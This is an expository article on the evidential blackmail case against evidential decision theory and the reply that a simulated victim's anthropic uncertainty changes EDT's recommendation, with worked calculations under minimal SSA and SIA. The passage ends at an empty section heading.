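# Anthropic uncertainty as a defense of evidential decision theory against evidential blackmail

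## The 2015 blackmail case against evidential decision theory

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is uncertain what its choices will lead to. Under most theories, the agent should maximize expected utility, which is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The theories differ in which probabilities they use. According to evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent should take the act that it would be the best news to learn it had taken, judged by probabilities conditional on the act. According to causal decision theory (CDT), an agent should take the act that causes the best results in expectation, holding fixed whatever the act cannot affect.

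In 2015 Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published a blackmail case in which an agent who follows EDT hands over $100 million and gets nothing for it. Johannes Treutlein replied in *Anthropic uncertainty in the Evidential Blackmail* (2017) that a victim whose blackmailer predicts her by simulation cannot know whether she is the simulation, and that this changes what EDT recommends.

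### Two formulas and a charge

Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, write the two theories side by side. They split the facts that matter to the agent into K, the facts that the act cannot influence, and C, the facts that it can. For an act A, with P for probability and u for utility:

EDT: V(A) = Σ_K P(K | A) · Σ_C P(C | K, A) · u(K, C, A)

CDT: U(A) = Σ_K P(K) · Σ_C P(C | K, A) · u(K, C, A)

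The formulas differ in one term, the weight given to facts beyond the agent's influence. EDT uses the probability of those facts given the act, P(K | A), while CDT uses their unconditional probability, P(K).

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student deciding whether to study for an exam. Suppose passing is worth 100 units of utility to him, the effort of studying subtracts 10, and he passes with probability 0.9 if he studies and 0.5 if he does not. The expected utility is 0.9 × 100 − 10 = 80 for studying and 0.5 × 100 = 50 for not studying. Passing belongs to C, since he can still influence it, and he should study according to both theories.

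If the exam was instead last week, his result is already in a sealed envelope, and whether he passed is now part of K. All he knows about the result is that 90% of students who keep studying after an exam turn out to have passed, compared with 50% of those who don't. If he takes those frequencies as his own probabilities, the EDT formula still gives 80 for studying and 50 for not studying, so according to EDT he should study tonight. The CDT formula uses the same probability of passing whether or not he studies, so studying comes out 10 lower.

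Studying tonight would be good news about the exam but would not improve the result. David Lewis gave this complaint its usual wording in *Causal decision theory* (1981, reprinted 1988), when he wrote that noncausal decision theory "commends an irrational policy of managing the news". The complaint is less decisive than it sounds. As Isaacs and Levinstein point out, someone who wants to know how well she would do by performing A has reason to consider only the worlds in which she performs A, and P(K | A) is how likely K is in those worlds.

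Lewis had in mind Newcomb's problem, in which an agent can take a closed box alone or take it together with a second box containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in the closed box if she expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if she expected the agent to take both. EDT favors taking one box, and CDT favors taking both. But philosophers still dispute the right answer, and some theories that ignore mere news value also favor taking one box. Isaacs and Levinstein therefore think the problem is a poor test of Lewis's charge. A critic of EDT would do better with a case in which only EDT goes wrong. They count the blackmail case as support for the charge, though they prefer an example of their own that doesn't need an exotic predictor.

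### The trading agent and the researcher

In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) describe an artificial agent that has grown rich playing the stock market. (Later writers date the case to 2015, the year of the conference that accepted a shorter version of the paper.) The agent has invested in a company whose chief executive is the subject of rumors. It assigns a 0.4% probability to a scandal that would force the executive to resign and cost the agent $150 million.

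An AI researcher known for his honesty has the agent's source code and can use it to predict the agent perfectly. He uses information the agent does not have to find out whether there is going to be a scandal. Then he predicts whether the agent would pay him $100 million on receiving a certain message. He sends the message in just two cases: (a) there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or (b) there is a scandal and the agent will refuse. In the message, he explains this procedure, states that either (a) or (b) is true without revealing which, and asks for the money. Fallenstein's forum post *Exploiting EDT* (2014) has the same story with the same figures.

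Each of the four combinations of scandal and letter is open to only one kind of agent.

| Scandal? | Letter? | An agent that would pay | An agent that would refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Cannot happen | 0.4% chance; loses $150 million |
| Yes | No | 0.4% chance; loses $150 million | Cannot happen |
| No | Yes | 99.6% chance; loses $100 million | Cannot happen |
| No | No | Cannot happen | 99.6% chance; loses nothing |

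When the letter arrives, an agent that follows EDT compares its expected loss conditional on the letter and each act. Given the letter, the probability of a scandal is 0 if the agent pays and 1 if it refuses, so the expected losses are $100 million and $150 million respectively. The agent pays because the expected loss is $50 million smaller. The researcher can foresee this, so he writes to such an agent whenever there is no scandal, which is nearly always.

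The sums look different ex ante, that is, before the letter arrives and over all the ways things might go. What the agent evaluates from there is a policy, a rule fixed in advance for what to do if the letter arrives. In millions of dollars, the expected losses are:

Policy of paying: 0.996 × 100 + 0.004 × 150 = 100.2

Policy of refusing: 0.996 × 0 + 0.004 × 150 = 0.6

### Why the two calculations disagree

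After receiving the letter, the agent compares the third row of the table, a payer in a world without a scandal, with the first, a refuser in a world with one. Before the letter arrives, those rows have chances of 99.6% and 0.4%. Conditioning on the letter removes that difference because it leaves each kind of agent with a single row, which then has probability 1. The calculation no longer includes the refuser's good row, with no scandal and no letter, or the payer's bad row, with a scandal but no letter.

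The chance of a scandal is 0.4% in both columns, so a policy of paying does not lower it. The policy only changes the circumstances in which the letter comes. The agent spends $100 million so that the letter, when it comes, is a sign that there is no scandal.

A defender of EDT can correctly answer that the letter has come, and that among agents who receive it, payers end up $50 million ahead of refusers. The arithmetic alone therefore does not settle the matter. Soares and Fallenstein also rely on the premise that the choice has no effect on whether the scandal has occurred, and that paying is therefore a needless loss either way.

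The defender's position is awkward because EDT gives the opposite advice before the letter arrives. An agent that follows EDT and hears of the scheme at that stage will expect to lose $0.6 million if it binds itself to refuse and $100.2 million if it leaves itself free to pay, so it would pay up to $99.6 million for the binding. This is true even if the researcher has already made his prediction, since EDT still counts the correlation between the binding and the prediction. The ranking reverses only when the agent reads the letter. In the comments on Fallenstein's post, the user abramdemski pointed out that a forewarned agent would send the researcher's e-mails straight to the spam folder and block his calls. Fallenstein agreed and took this as a sign that EDT is not stable under self-modification, because an agent that follows it will handicap its later self.

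Soares and Fallenstein use cases like this one to motivate "updateless" decision theories, which rank policies instead of single acts, choose the policy that is best ex ante and keep to it whatever the agent then learns. EDT can also be made updateless, and *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* distinguishes that version from "updateful" EDT, in which the agent acts on the probabilities it has after taking in everything it knows. An agent following updateless EDT refuses the blackmailer, so the case is an objection to EDT in its usual form, in which the agent conditions on the letter before comparing acts.

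### Why CDT refuses

Soares and Fallenstein draw the case as a causal graph with nodes for the scandal, the researcher's decision to write, the agent's payment and the agent's utility. To evaluate an act under CDT, one cuts every arrow that leads into the payment node, sets the node to "pay" or "refuse", and follows the change forward along the remaining arrows. No arrow leads from the payment to the scandal, so the calculation uses the same probability of scandal, s, for both acts, namely the one the agent holds after reading the letter. In millions, paying costs 100 + 150s and refusing costs 150s, so refusing costs 100 less for every value of s. This is true even when s = 1, the value an agent will reach if it knows that it follows CDT, since the researcher writes to refusers only when there is a scandal.

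The same paper also criticizes CDT, using a second blackmail case in which only a payment can stop a computer virus. An agent that follows CDT pays, and would have done better if it were known to refuse. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, find something odd even in CDT's correct answer to the letter case. When the refusing agent uses causal reasoning to work out what would have happened had it paid, it arrives at a world that contains the letter, the scandal and the payment, which means a perfect predictor made a mistake. Under their own theory, an agent considers which output of its decision procedure would have the best results, and treats an accurate prediction as depending on that output. This agent also refuses. The two theories thus agree about the letter although they disagree about the boxes in Newcomb's problem, and a critic of EDT needs this contrast.

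### The termite version

The case is now better known in Yudkowsky and Soares's version, called XOR blackmail. (XOR, or "exclusive or", is true when exactly one of two statements is true.) A homeowner has heard a rumor that termites have done $1,000,000 of damage to her house. A greedy but honest predictor learns whether the rumor is true and sends her a letter demanding $1,000 only if either there are no termites and she will pay, or there are termites and she will not. Once she receives the letter, she loses $1,000 if she pays and $1,000,000 if she refuses, so an agent who follows EDT pays. Judged in advance, however, a policy of paying costs her $1,000 whenever there are no termites and saves her nothing when there are.

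The smaller demand also lets the blackmail work with a less accurate predictor. With the original figures, it works only if the researcher's error rate is below roughly 0.2%. Suppose he errs 1% of the time, about payers and refusers alike. An agent that refuses after getting the letter is then either a refuser whom he predicted correctly, with a scandal on the way (0.004 × 0.99 = 0.00396), or a refuser whom he mistook for a payer, with no scandal (0.996 × 0.01 = 0.00996). The probability of a scandal given the letter and refusal falls to about 28%, the expected loss from refusing falls to about $43 million, and an agent that follows EDT refuses to pay. In the termite version, the damage is a thousand times the demand, so the predictor can be wrong far more often. If the homeowner also starts with a 0.4% chance of termites and the predictor is wrong one time in ten, the expected loss given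 the letter is still about $35,000 if the homeowner refuses and about $1,400 if the homeowner pays.

### Why self-knowledge does not help

Defenders of EDT already had an answer to an older counterexample, the smoking lesion. In that example, a lesion causes both a love of smoking and lung cancer, while smoking itself does no harm. Smoking is evidence of the lesion, so EDT seems to forbid it. The philosopher Ellery Eells replied that an agent who knows her own beliefs and desires already has that evidence, because she can feel the craving. Once she has taken the craving into account, she learns nothing more about the lesion from whether she smokes, so EDT permits smoking. This reply is called the tickle defense, after the inner sign the agent notices, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Critics object that some agents lack such knowledge of themselves.

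Fallenstein thought the reply was strong and wanted a better case against evidential decision theory. An AI system would know its own utility function, so it would know whether it valued "smoking" before it chose. The smoking lesion was therefore never a convincing problem for such an agent.

In the blackmail case, the scandal and the payment have no common cause that introspection could reveal, and they are independent before the letter arrives. The letter correlates them by selection, because the agent receives it in only two of the four possible combinations of scandal and payment. An agent that knows it is a payer can infer from the letter that there is probably no scandal. But to evaluate refusal, it must still condition on refusing, and given a perfect predictor and an honest letter, refusal implies a scandal.

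Abramdemski tried the tickle defense in the comments on the forum post. On this defense, the agent knows that it is the paying type, so it knows that the researcher predicted payment, and it should keep believing this even when it supposes that it refuses. It could then refuse without losing anything. Abramdemski found the argument implausible because, if the agent supposes that it refuses, it should more likely suppose that the researcher foresaw the refusal. If the researcher is a perfect predictor, an unforeseen refusal has probability zero, and no amount of self-knowledge can make the agent expect one.

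Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that the victim pays even with perfect self-knowledge. They say that ratification, the requirement that an act still look best to someone who is sure she will perform it, does not save her either, because she pays even when she knows she will. In their view, she can escape only by giving paying a probability of exactly zero, since EDT then cannot compute probabilities conditional on paying. They do not consider this a defense, because someone would have to identify the right act for her beforehand and then convince her that she will choose it.

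All of these calculations take the prediction as given. Soares and Fallenstein stipulate that the researcher predicts perfectly from source code, but they do not say how. He might prove a theorem about the program or run it on a copy of the letter. In discussing the virus case, they remark that an agent that sticks to its policy of refusing is in a sense acting as if it could not tell whether it was seeing the virus or was only the blackmailer's prediction. If the blackmailer predicts by running the program, the agent may really be unable to tell.

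## The 2017 reply: the agent may be the blackmailer's simulation

Treutlein used this possibility to defend EDT in a post on Caspar Oesterheld's blog on 12 May 2017. At the time, he was writing a longer piece on anthropic uncertainty in problems like Newcomb's. Anthropic uncertainty is uncertainty about which observer one is. An agent can know everything else, including that one real agent and one simulation are reading the same letter, and still not know which of the two it is.

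In Treutlein's view, anyone whose actions a predictor simulates should be uncertain in this way. A simulated agent that knew it was simulated would be in a different situation from the real agent, so its choice would be a poor guide to the real agent's.

### Forerunners in Newcomb's problem

The idea predates the blackmail case and comes from work on Newcomb's problem, the choice between taking a closed box alone and taking a second box as well. In a November 2005 blog post, *Dude, it's like you read my mind*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wanted to justify taking only the closed box without requiring the future to affect the past.

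Aaronson starts from the claim that anyone who can reliably predict this one choice can predict everything else about the chooser. He imagines a chooser who remembers a childhood summer camp, counts the letters in the camp's name, a counselor's name and "candy bar", gets 27, and takes one box because 27 is odd. The predictor would need her memories to foresee that. Aaronson concludes that the predictor must be running a simulation so detailed that it is a copy of the chooser, and that the chooser cannot know she is not that copy. She cannot find out by pinching herself, because the copy would do the same. Since the copy's choice determines what goes into the closed box, she should take only that box.

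The statistician Radford Neal (2006) makes the same argument in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*. The journal *Mind* had rejected a paper he wrote on it some twenty years earlier, and he credits Aaronson and a blogger called Count Iblis with finding the idea independently in late 2005. Neal would accept the usual case for taking both boxes, except that it ignores how the predictor gets her accuracy. Robert Nozick, who first discussed the problem in print, had strengthened that case by imagining a friend who can see into both boxes and would certainly advise taking both. Neal answers that if the chooser is a simulation, the friend may not be there, and that if he is there and understands the situation, he will advise taking one box.

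Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, give a numerical version of the argument for Newcomb's problem. If the chooser gives equal probability to being the real agent and being the simulation, then under CDT taking one box beats taking both by 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500. Anthropic uncertainty can therefore lead CDT to the choice that EDT already favors in Newcomb's problem, whereas in the blackmail case EDT is the theory that needs defending.

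### Who reads the letter

A reconstruction of the argument for the trading agent begins with the researcher running a copy of the agent before he decides whether to write. He has to do this whether or not there is a scandal, because both of the conditions under which he writes depend on how the agent would respond to the letter. He therefore shows the copy the letter.

The copy must have the same evidence as the real agent, including the same words to read and the same memories, so that no test it can perform will reveal that it is a copy. If the agent could detect simulations, it could refuse in all of them and do as it liked in reality, which would make the prediction useless.

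| Scandal? | Agent's response to the letter | Does the copy read the letter? | Does the real agent read it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Pays | Yes | No |
| Yes | Refuses | Yes | Yes |
| No | Pays | Yes | Yes |
| No | Refuses | Yes | No |

The real agent reads the letter in only two of the four rows, and EDT's calculation in favor of paying used only those two. But the copy reads the letter in all four, so an agent who may be the copy cannot rule out any of these possible worlds by seeing it.

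The researcher's honesty guarantees the truth only of letters he sends. The copy's letter is a test input, so its claim that exactly one of his two conditions holds can be false. If there is no scandal and the agent refuses, neither condition holds, even though the copy has read that one does. The researcher then sends no letter, so he deceives no one outside the simulation. An agent that reads the letter and refuses can therefore infer only that there is a scandal or that it is the copy.

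### The calculation with one simulation

To turn this into probabilities, the agent needs a rule for what to believe when it does not know which observer it is. Suppose it uses the minimal-reference-class self-sampling assumption (minimal SSA), under which an observation rules out a world only if nobody in that world makes it.

The name comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's self-sampling assumption, on which one should reason as if one were a random sample from all the observers in some reference class. In Neal's notation, C is the reference class and D is the set of observers who have made the same observation as the agent. One multiplies each hypothesis's prior probability by |D|/|C|, the share of the class that has made the observation. The minimal version includes only those observers in the reference class, so C and D are the same set. The ratio is then 1 in any world where somebody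 makes the observation, and worlds where nobody makes it are ruled out.

With a 0.4% prior probability of scandal and a reader in every world, the result for either act is:

P(scandal | letter, act) = (0.004 × 1) / (0.004 × 1 + 0.996 × 1) = 0.004

The copy ensures that both worlds have a reader, whichever act the agent chooses. Without it, one world would have none, so one of those 1s would become a 0 and the agent would be certain about the scandal, as in the original calculation.

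Suppose also that the copy cares about the real agent's money, and that the two respond to the letter in the same way because they are the same program with the same input. The expected loss is then $100.2 million for paying and $0.6 million for refusing, so EDT recommends refusing. These figures are the same as the ex ante ones, even though the agent has read the letter and taken it into account.

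The result does not depend on the amounts. Let p be the prior probability of scandal, d the demand and L the loss from the scandal. The expected loss is (1 − p)d + pL from paying and pL from refusing, so refusing is better by (1 − p)d. The homeowner with the termite letter should therefore refuse too, even though the possible damage is a thousand times the demand.

Suppose the agent divides the probability of each world equally between those who read the letter in it. If it refuses, it should be 99.8% sure that it is the simulated copy, because the copy is the only reader in a world without a scandal. If it pays, it should be 50.2% sure. In the original calculation, refusing was terrible news because it indicated a scandal, but now it mostly indicates that the agent is a simulation whose real counterpart will never hear from the researcher.

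### "More updateless"

According to Treutlein, anthropic uncertainty makes decision theories "more updateless", because the agent starts reasoning from a more impartial stance, without yet knowing its exact position in the thought experiment. The ex ante figures also come from such a stance.

An updateless agent also refuses to pay, but it does so because of its policy, which it would keep even if the letter were informative. The agent in the reply does condition on the letter, but learns nothing about the scandal from it. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* distinguishes what an agent believes from what it maximizes given those beliefs. An agent can coherently decline to shift its beliefs on anthropic grounds and still judge single acts by their expected utility given everything it knows.

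The two approaches give different results if the agent is certain that it is real and still faces a perfect prediction. It is then back in the original case, where only the updateless agent refuses. Treutlein's "more" is therefore apt, because the reply makes EDT behave like an updateless theory only while the agent cannot tell whether it is real or simulated.

As long as that lasts, the reply also removes the instability that Fallenstein saw in EDT. An agent that hears of the scheme in advance expects to refuse anyway, so it has no reason to pay to bind itself to refusing.

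Treutlein made the underlying point more generally in an Effective Altruism Forum comment about a different argument. He imagined two equally likely worlds, each with one real version of a person. One world also contains 1,000 simulations that she cannot tell from herself and whose acts have no impact. If she combines CDT with a self-sampling rule, she will think she is almost certainly a simulation in that world, and will give little weight to what her acts achieve there. EDT avoids this because her choice is evidence about what every version of her does. She should act as if she controlled the real person and all the simulations, which in this example is also what someone coordinating them ex ante would recommend. Likewise, the agent in the blackmail case can decide without first finding out whether it is the copy.

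The same reasoning helps EDT in Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. An EDT agent that sees the $1,000,000 has no reason to leave the $1,000, so a good predictor will not put the million there. *Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb’s problem* considers whether such an agent could do better by committing in advance, and finds that this depends on a detail of how agents plan ahead, while anthropic uncertainty "seems to do the trick unambiguously". Suppose the predictor shows a simulation a full box and fills the real one only if the simulation leaves the $1,000. An agent that sees a full box may be that simulation. Taking both boxes is then evidence that the real box is empty and that the real agent will get only $1,000.

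### What the calculation assumes

The calculation rests on four assumptions. The first is that the researcher predicts by simulation. Neal thinks this is the only plausible way to predict a difficult human choice so accurately, and that anyone who proposes a predictor who uses neither simulation nor backward causation should at least hint at how she works. Cooper and colleagues suggest that a literal simulation may not be needed. Whether an agent should identify with something may depend only on how that thing behaves or functions. If so, a prediction that is certain to match the agent's act might count as a copy. Other writers have doubts about both ideas.

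The agent must also be unable to distinguish the copy's evidence from its own. The researcher can meet this condition without being infallible. Neal points out that a predictor might run a highly accurate simulation but have a careless assistant who mixes up some of the results. The final predictions would often be wrong, but the person in front of the boxes would have no more reason than before to think she was real. Errors in the simulation itself are more damaging, for instance if the simulation fails whenever the subject thinks of one particular argument.

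The calculation also assumes that the simulated agent shares the real agent's goals, which lets it count only the real agent's losses. Aaronson states this assumption in the comments under his post, writing that even a simulated chooser aims to maximize the real one's earnings. Neal suggests that she might do so because she sympathizes with her real counterpart, or because she had always meant to give the money to charity. The trading agent easily satisfies the assumption if it is programmed to increase the balance of a particular account, since its copy is programmed to increase the balance of the same account.

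The last issue is the rule for self-locating belief. Neal's own rule is close to minimal SSA, though he rejects reference classes as arbitrary. He would condition only on the fact that someone with all the agent's memories exists. If the copy is exact, such a person is reading the letter in every world, so the probability of scandal again stays at 0.4%.

Other rules also depend on the number of observers. Cooper and colleagues illustrate the disagreement with a predictor who is right 75% of the time in Newcomb's problem. She flips a coin. On heads she fills the closed box at random, and on tails she simulates the agent and follows its choice. On one view, "halfing", the agent learns nothing about the coin from facing the boxes, since it would face them either way. Heads and tails stay equally likely, so the agent has a 1/4 chance of being the simulation. On the rival view, "thirding", tails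 is more likely because two observers face the boxes on tails and only one on heads, which raises that chance to 1/3.

The number of observers also varies in the blackmail case. If the researcher sends the letter, both the agent and the copy read it. If he doesn't, only the copy does. Whether he sends it depends on both the scandal and the agent's response. The difference between one reader and two doesn't matter under minimal SSA, but under a rule that counts readers, the probability of scandal can again depend on whether the agent pays.

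## Later work on self-locating belief and what it does to the reply

The best-known rule that counts readers is the self-indication assumption (SIA). Under SIA, the agent multiplies each world's prior probability by the number of observers in it who make the observation, which is |D| in Neal's notation. Under the maximal-reference-class self-sampling assumption (maximal SSA), the agent instead multiplies by the share of the world's observers who make the observation. This share is |D|/|C|, where C now contains every observer in the world.

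### The blackmail under SIA

The following calculation is a reconstruction that applies the definition of SIA in Anthony DiGiovanni's *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (2024) to the 2015 case. It still assumes that the copy cares about the real agent's money and responds as the real agent does.

If the agent refuses, the letter has two readers in a world with a scandal and one in a world without. If the agent pays, these numbers are reversed. With one simulation and a 0.4% prior probability of scandal:

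P(scandal | letter, pay) = (0.004 × 1) / (0.004 × 1 + 0.996 × 2) ≈ 0.2%

P(scandal | letter, refuse) = (0.004 × 2) / (0.004 × 2 + 0.996 × 1) ≈ 0.8%

Refusing is again evidence of the scandal, but only weak evidence. The expected loss is about $100.1 million from paying and $1.2 million from refusing, so EDT still recommends refusing.

More generally, let the researcher run n simulations, and let q be the prior probability of scandal, B the demand and L the loss from the scandal. The expected losses are:

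Paying: [qnL + (1 − q)(n + 1)B] / (n + 1 − q)

Refusing: q(n + 1)L / (n + q)

Subtracting one from the other and cancelling the common factor 1 − q shows that an agent following EDT with SIA pays when

B/L < q(2n + 1) / [(n + 1)(n + q)]

With no simulations, the right-hand side is q/q = 1, so the agent pays whenever the demand is smaller than the loss, which is the original result for EDT. At the original stakes, B/L is 2/3, so with one simulation the agent pays only if q is above 0.8. With two, q would have to be above 4/3, which is impossible, so the agent never pays.

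The homeowner with the termite letter fares worse, because the demand is only a thousandth of the damage. With one simulation, she pays if the prior probability of termites is above about 0.07%. The table gives expected losses for both victims at a prior of 0.4%.

| Beliefs | Trading agent pays | Trading agent refuses | Homeowner pays | Homeowner refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No simulation | $100 million | $150 million | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |
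| One simulation, minimal SSA | $100.2 million | $0.6 million | $4,996 | $4,000 |
| One simulation, SIA | $100.1 million | $1.2 million | $3,002 | $7,968 |

The minimal SSA row is also the ex ante row, so a homeowner who uses SIA pays even though a policy of paying costs her $996 more in expectation. She would refuse if the predictor ran at least eight simulations, but a predictor who can foresee her response from one run has no obvious reason to run eight. Under SIA, the reply therefore works for the case Treutlein was answering but not for the version that is now better known.

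Maximal SSA gives the same results as SIA if every world has the same number of observers, because |C| then cancels. This assumption is natural here because the real agent exists whether or not it gets a letter. If worlds with a scandal had more observers, the letter would be evidence against a scandal for that reason alone.

### Briggs's bets

Philosophers have mostly used the Sleeping Beauty problem to argue about whether an agent that follows EDT is entitled to use SIA. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her only on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, erase her memory of that day, and wake her again on Tuesday. Under SIA, her probability for heads on waking is 1/3, because tails has twice as many wakings. Under minimal SSA, it stays at 1/2.

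In 2010 R. A. Briggs described a Dutch book against an agent that combines EDT with SIA. A Dutch book is a set of bets that the agent accepts one by one but that together guarantee a loss. DiGiovanni's essay restates the bets with a small bonus ε, so that the agent strictly prefers to accept each one. With ε at $1, Beauty is offered a bet on Sunday that wins $17 on heads and loses $14 on tails, for an expected value of $1.50. At each waking she is offered a second bet that loses $19 on heads and wins $6 on tails. Since she follows EDT, she assumes that if the coin landed tails she takes this bet on both days and wins $12 in total. She therefore values the second bet at 1/3 × (−19) + 2/3 × 12 ≈ $1.67 and accepts it. She ends up $2 poorer whether the coin lands heads (17 − 19) or tails (12 − 14).

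She accepts the second bet because she counts the second waking twice, once in the probability of tails and once in the winnings. If she assigned heads a probability of 1/2, she would value the bet at −$3.50 and decline it. She would also decline it if she kept SIA but followed CDT, since she would then count only one day's winnings. Conitzer (2015) explains in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* that Briggs proved both combinations safe from Dutch books in a range of similar problems.

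The homeowner who pays under SIA double-counts in a similar way. If she refuses and there are termites, two observers read the letter, so she doubles the weight of that world. But there is only one house, and her EDT calculation already includes all the damage to it.

Not everyone accepts the pairing of EDT with halfing and CDT with thirding. *A Dutch book for CDT thirders* (2020) gives a Dutch book against CDT with SIA in a generalized version of the problem, and combines it with Briggs's bets to argue for halfing whichever decision theory is right. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) also defends halfing, partly on the ground that CDT is unsuitable for Beauty's situation.

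### When minimal SSA matches the ex ante view

Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proved a more general result in 2022. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues restate it and prove it again in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023). They represent a decision problem as a tree and group together the points that the agent cannot tell apart. Under their belief rule, generalized double halving, the agent counts each possible course of events once if it passes through the current group of points, however many times it does so. Minimal SSA treats worlds in the same way. In their version of EDT, the agent assumes that any change in its choice applies at every point in the group.

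A strategy is then stable, meaning the agent never wants to depart from it, exactly when its choice in each group is the best one ex ante, holding fixed its choices in the other groups. Every ex ante optimal strategy is therefore stable, but when there are several groups, a stable strategy may not be ex ante optimal. In one of their examples, the agent can settle on a strategy worth 1 because changing either of its two choices alone would not improve it, although changing both would give the agent 1.25.

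In the blackmail with a simulation, everyone who reads the letter belongs to a single group. There are no choices at other groups to hold fixed, so the stable strategy is the best one ex ante. The theorem applies to problems in which the agent's choice at a group does not affect the chance of reaching that group, and the blackmail meets this condition only because a copy always reads the letter.

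DiGiovanni points out that the result depends on two conditions. Agents must be in exactly the same epistemic situation if and only if they act identically, and each must care about the others' payoffs as much as its own. The first condition fails in a case from Conitzer's 2015 paper. Beauty wakes on both Monday and Tuesday and again forgets Monday. One coin toss determines whether Monday's room is white or black. A second determines whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite of Monday's color. On Sunday a bookmaker sells her, for 20, a bet that pays 42 if Tuesday's room is grey. Whenever she wakes in a white or black room, he offers her, for 24, a bet that pays 33 if Tuesday's room is the opposite of Monday's color.

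In a white room, Beauty should give "opposite" a probability of 2/3, whether she is a halfer or a thirder. White and black rooms are symmetrical, so accepting the bet in a white room is strong evidence that she also accepts it in a black one. If she follows EDT, she expects to gain 2/3 × 18 − 1/3 × 24 = 4 by accepting. But the full set of bets loses 2 however the coins land. Seeing white has ruled out the world with a black room on Monday and a grey one on Tuesday, the only one where betting in a black room loses her money.

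The same trick works on the homeowner. Suppose the predictor tosses a coin to decide whether the copy's letter is on white or black paper, and uses the other color for any letter that is actually sent. The homeowner reads a white letter and assumes that she would answer a black one in the same way. If she refuses and there are termites, someone always reads a white letter, because the copy and the real homeowner get one of each color. If she refuses and there are no termites, only the copy reads a letter, and it is white half the time. So under minimal SSA her probability of termites is 0.004 / (0.004 + 0.498) ≈ 0.8%, the same as under SIA. The two also agree on the probabilities if she pays, so she pays. For the reply to work, she must be unable to tell whether she is the copy, and the two of them must also have exactly the same evidence, down to the color of the paper.

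### Should beliefs answer to bets?

All of these arguments judge a belief rule by how well an agent does when acting on it. In a second paper from 2015, *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, Conitzer gives an example that calls for caution about this test. Beauty wakes on three days and presses Left or Right each time. She gets $200 if she never presses Right, $300 if she presses it once, nothing if she presses it twice and $100 if she presses it three times. If she follows CDT and expects to press the same button on both of the other days, pressing Right looks $100 better whichever button that is. She therefore presses Right every time and gets $100, when she would have got $200 by pressing Left every time.

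Conitzer then adds a coin that leads to this game with probability 99% and otherwise to a game that pays $100 for each press of Left. Beauty does better if she mistakenly reverses the two probabilities, since she then presses Left. The example depends on Beauty following CDT, since an agent following EDT would press Left anyway, but it shows that a belief can lead to better results without being correct.

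DiGiovanni goes further and defends agents that combine EDT with SIA or maximal SSA. If Beauty learns on Sunday about Briggs's bets and can commit herself, EDT tells her to commit to taking only the first one, so nobody can reliably exploit her. If she wakes without having committed, she thinks tails more likely, and DiGiovanni sees no reason for her to choose as if it were still Sunday. He also objects to choosing a belief rule to suit a decision theory. Someone unsure whether EDT or CDT is right would have to adjust her beliefs about the coin to match her confidence in each theory, which he finds a bizarre way of forming beliefs about the world.

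DiGiovanni argues separately for the rules that count observers. The probability that I make an observation in a given world is the probability that I exist there multiplied by the probability that I am one of the observers who make it. If "I" could equally be any observer in that world, the second factor is the share of observers who make the observation. Taking my existence as given leads to maximal SSA, while thinking it more likely in worlds with more observers leads to SIA. He accepts that a supporter of minimal SSA can reject the first step and say that "I" could only have been this particular person.

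He accepts that an uncommitted agent pays the blackmailer, because he takes refusal to imply the disaster, as it does when there is no copy.

Jesse Clifton, who had commented on a draft of DiGiovanni's essay, agrees in later comments that anthropic updating is not the main problem. He was discussing an example in which an agent following EDT exploits the extra weight that SIA gives to worlds with many copies of the agent. Clifton thinks the agent's behavior is bad, but he blames the way EDT manages the news. He cites XOR blackmail as another case that arguably makes managing the news look silly. He suggests considering a theory based on counterfactuals, such as functional decision theory, without necessarily making the agent updateless. If he is right, changing the beliefs of an agent that follows EDT leaves the main problem unsolved.

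But Clifton also has some sympathy for minimal SSA for reasons unrelated to bets. Suppose someone draws a ball from an urn that is equally likely to contain 10 balls or 100. She does not conclude that the urn is ten times as likely to contain 100 because there would then be ten times as many balls she could have drawn. Clifton doubts that an observer should reason differently about herself. This kind of argument would help the reply more than Briggs's bets do, because it would give the homeowner a reason to use minimal SSA other than that it saves her money.

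### The same help for CDT

Simulations can also bring CDT closer to the ex ante view, as in the earlier calculation for Newcomb's problem. A 1997 theorem by Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein covers problems in which the agent's choice is linked to the rest of the world only through exact copies. In such problems, an agent that follows CDT with SIA and expects to follow an ex ante optimal policy has no reason to depart from it. Cooper and colleagues extend the theorem to predictors and twins whose behavior depends on the agent's policy in more complicated ways, provided that the dependence is differentiable, so it has no jumps or kinks.

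Their theorems guarantee that CDT permits the best policy, but CDT may also permit others. In one example, Dorothea plays a prisoner's dilemma against her twin, who decides twice, with her memory erased in between. Each time, the twin acts as if she had simulated Dorothea three times and followed the majority with probability 5/6. Dorothea does best ex ante if she cooperates with probability 0.88. CDT with SIA permits this, but it also permits her to defect every time, or to cooperate with probability 0.36, which is the worst policy available to her.

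Under the same approach, a CDT agent that allows for one simulation still refuses the blackmail when the prior probability of scandal is 0.4%. If the prior is above 2/3, paying is also stable. An agent that expects to pay then thinks it is probably the copy in a world with a scandal, where refusing would cause the researcher to send the real agent a letter, and the real agent would pay. Anthropic uncertainty can thus give a CDT agent a reason to pay that it did not have before.

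Cooper and colleagues also prove that the approach has a limit. If the dependence can be discontinuous, there is a decision problem in which CDT rejects the only ex ante optimal policy, whatever reasonable self-locating beliefs the agent holds. They count beliefs as reasonable if the agent gives some credence to being each exact copy that might exist, and none to being in a situation that cannot arise.

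### Must the victim think she may be a copy?

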